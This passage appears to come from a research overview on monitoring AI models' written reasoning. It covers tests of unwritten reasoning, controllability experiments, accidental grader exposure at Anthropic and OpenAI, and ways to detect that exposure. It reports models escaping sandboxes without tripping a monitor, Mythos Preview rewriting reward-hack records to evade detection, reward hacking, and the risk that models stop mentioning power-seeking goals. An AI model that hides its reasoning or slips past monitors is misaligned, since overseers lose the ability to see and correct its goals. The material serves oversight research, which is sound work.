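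### Reasoning a model has to write

A high score on a difficult task may not carry over to an easy one. Korbak and colleagues and a separate 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues both distinguish necessity from propensity, and this distinction may help explain the results above. A model usually needs to work through the theorems in its text to solve a hard physics problem, but it can agree with a user's moral judgment without writing out any reasoning.

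Redwood Research expects that training against a model's reasoning mostly changes what the model tends to write and does little to improve its ability to think without writing. If so, a developer who tests only hard tasks could see a steady score even as the model stops making the optional remarks that would have revealed its motives.

A developer can find out what a model must write down by testing what it can do without writing. Anthropic's 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model could solve much harder mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It makes the narrower claim that Mythos Preview doesn't reliably hide long chains of dependent steps. This claim, like the argument of Korbak and colleagues, relies on the limit to how much a model can work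 out without writing.

This argument would fail if the text contained a private code. Anthropic tested for one by replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase. A paraphrase should destroy information hidden in the choice of words, but the model still solved mathematics problems as well as before. This is good evidence against a code in the model's mathematical reasoning, though it doesn't show whether the model left out a motive. Anthropic also found that the model benefits slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. It can evidently do some calculations in parallel while producing the filler, but Anthropic says it can't carry out a long sequence of steps this way.

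The limit on unwritten reasoning has since risen. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the weakening AISI found in its tests before release came faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The earlier models tested could manage only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. These times measure the difficulty of mathematics problems, so they don't show how complicated a plan to evade oversight could be before a model had to write it down. But they do mean that a developer can't assume an argument about Mythos Preview still holds for Astra.

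Monitoring actions alone is becoming less dependable too. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Even with its safeguards switched off, the model refused in 64% of the trials, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all trials. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

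### How well models can control their reasoning

A model that knows someone is reading its reasoning might try to change what it writes. Creating a realistic motive for this is hard, so researchers instead measure whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a 2026 test with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a standard problem with one instruction, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence.

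The 13 models that OpenAI tested followed instructions about their reasoning, such as leaving out a word, in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. Larger models complied somewhat more often, and models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced one small model's score by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI took the low scores as good news, since models that fail at these instructions may also be unable to keep a plan out of their reasoning.

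Van Deventer and colleagues found that two of the models they studied begin their reasoning with "Okay" with a probability above 99%. When told to write in capitals or start every sentence with a certain marker, these models fail as soon as they write that word. When the researchers banned the usual first words and added an example of reasoning that followed the instruction, average compliance rose from 8% to 49% for one model and from 3% to 37% for the other. A model doesn't need an unusual first word to conceal a plan later in its reasoning, so the original test may understate how much control models have, which makes its results less reassuring.

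The interventions mostly helped models add text or change its style. They helped less with instructions to leave something out, which are closer to what an auditor fears. Across the twelve models, those better at avoiding a specified word tended to have less monitorable reasoning on the physics test (a rank correlation of −0.55), while those better at adding text or changing style tended to have more (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74). With so few models, and most physics scores near the maximum, these figures are only descriptive. Still, they are a good reason to report omission separately, as Van Deventer and colleagues recommend, because an average over all the instructions could hide a change in the ability to omit.

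Low control may also be easy to raise. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that a small amount of fine-tuning raised average control from 2.9% to 8.8% on types of task outside the training. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control, so its earlier result for one small model doesn't hold generally. It also found that better base models and some changes in architecture improve the ability to reason without written steps. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use.

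### Accidental grading at Anthropic

In the accidental grading cases, developers used these tools to work out whether training had already damaged a model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the code included preference models, which could have lowered a response's score because of the content of its reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

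Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The paraphrase test can't settle the question, because a model can leave out a thought without using a code. Google's model mentioned fewer of its hacks after an accidental penalty, so the concern is realistic, but the pressure in Anthropic's case may have been much weaker.

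Redwood Research adds that this was at least Anthropic's second independent incident. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also notes that Anthropic relies little on its models' written reasoning when assessing the risk they pose, so protecting that reasoning was not among the company's top priorities.

### What a stable score can miss at OpenAI

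OpenAI found its own cases after building a system that automatically detects graders with access to the model's reasoning. According to Redwood Research, such graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking this had done little harm.

The first was that seeing the reasoning had no clear effect on the grader's scores. Graders that could see it agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access, given slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. Redwood answers that two such graders might disagree 3% of the time, and the comparison would then not reveal a grader whose score depended on the reasoning 1% of the time.

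OpenAI's second reason was that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood considers the two results together moderately strong evidence because they rule out a large, easily measured effect.

They don't rule out the loss of something rare. Redwood imagines that the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, and that the grader lowers the reward only for those. The share of all attempts affected is

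$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015,$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood's post gives a figure ten times larger, which would be right for another case it considers, where seeing the reasoning changes the grader's score 1% of the time.

The model could learn to stop mentioning these goals without changing the rest of its reasoning. A score based on hints, theorems and coding hacks would then stay the same. Adding the goals to the test would hardly help if they remained equally rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the cases in a sample of 1,000, and one of those catches depends on the model mentioning such a goal. If the model stopped mentioning it, the detection rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points, while chance typically moves a rate measured on 1,000 cases by about one point.

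Whether so little pressure could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. With the corrected figure, about 150 million of these would come from penalized attempts, or 15,000 attempts out of a billion if each averages 10,000 tokens. That number is not negligible, since the experiments in which an output penalty obscured the reasoning in a terminal task used 10,000 attempts. But those experiments applied the penalty throughout a short run, and nobody has shown that penalties scattered among a billion attempts have the same effect. Redwood assumes that weak pressure adds up roughly in proportion, and says it knows of no strong evidence against this.

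OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and nearly all of them affected more samples than the accident had. The pressure didn't substantially change the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, but thinks a habit of occasionally mentioning misaligned goals might change at a different speed.

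A direct search would be more sensitive than an average score. If a model mentions such goals in 0.1% of attempts, reading 3,000 attempts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mention. Redwood acknowledges that OpenAI's staff may have read enough to know that this particular problem didn't occur. The search should include a version of the model from before the exposure, because finding nothing in the later version could mean either that the model never had such goals or that it had learned not to mention them.

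Even in this scenario, Redwood expects that the reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage. But the developer would lose evidence of the goals themselves, and so the chance to correct them before the model acted on them. Overall, Redwood says that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things. It also says that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

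### Checking for exposure

A developer can look for faulty graders without measuring monitorability at all. Redwood Research suggests reading about 100 random examples of the exact input that reward functions receive. If a share p of episodes exposes the reasoning, the chance that n random examples include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the known incidents, this gives:

| Incident | Share exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 examples |
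|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Earlier Opus 4.6 error | 0.01% at most | 1% at most |

Finding the smallest of these with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 examples. Redwood therefore suggests concentrating some of the sampling on influential parts of training, such as the end. Since Anthropic's larger error affected only certain kinds of task, sampling from each kind separately would also help. Whoever reads the examples has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication about this may have contributed to the incidents.

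An automated check changes the reasoning and leaves everything else alone, much as a concept intervention changes one concept. If R is the reward function, x the prompt, z the original reasoning, z′ the altered reasoning and o the output, the developer computes

$$\Delta = R(x, z', o) - R(x, z, o).$$

A grader that can't see the reasoning should give both versions of an attempt the same score, apart from random variation. The developer can measure that variation by grading the same unaltered attempt twice. If scores run from 0 to 1 and repeated gradings vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting an average change of 0.01 at two standard errors would take about 800 pairs.

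Some of the altered versions should include a stated plan to cheat, because a grader that penalizes only such plans might score a harmless rewording the same as the original. Otherwise the developer could miss the kind of rare penalty in Redwood's scenario. The check also detects only direct exposure. When a penalty on outputs spills over into the reasoning, changing the reasoning alone doesn't affect the reward, so the check misses the spillover.

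A test of the finished model is only useful if the developer hasn't trained the model to pass it. Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its training monitors, alignment audits or monitors of models in use. When one of them finds a problem, staff build a simple, separate test that recreates the problem and use that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, so that a good result from the original monitor is still informative. Anthropic also keeps public test sets out of training by filtering for marker strings. Besides the technical error, it discloses one exception, in which filters with access to the reasoning selected some of the examples the model learned to imitate.

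Developers also need known cases of misbehavior to find out what a monitor misses. Anthropic gave its training monitor a set of realistic reward hacks, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough for Anthropic to rate them as severe problems. One hack it didn't reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite the records of detected hacks to make the hacks harder to catch. With one attempt at each, the model lowered the detection rates but never enough for a hack to escape a severe rating. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for that rating.

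Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against this monitor. That is reasonable while the monitor stays out of training, but a model rewarded for passing it would get many more than 50 attempts. Keeping monitors out of training also doesn't guarantee that tests cover what matters. Anthropic reports that the most concerning behavior it saw in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared during complex internal use, not in its evaluations.
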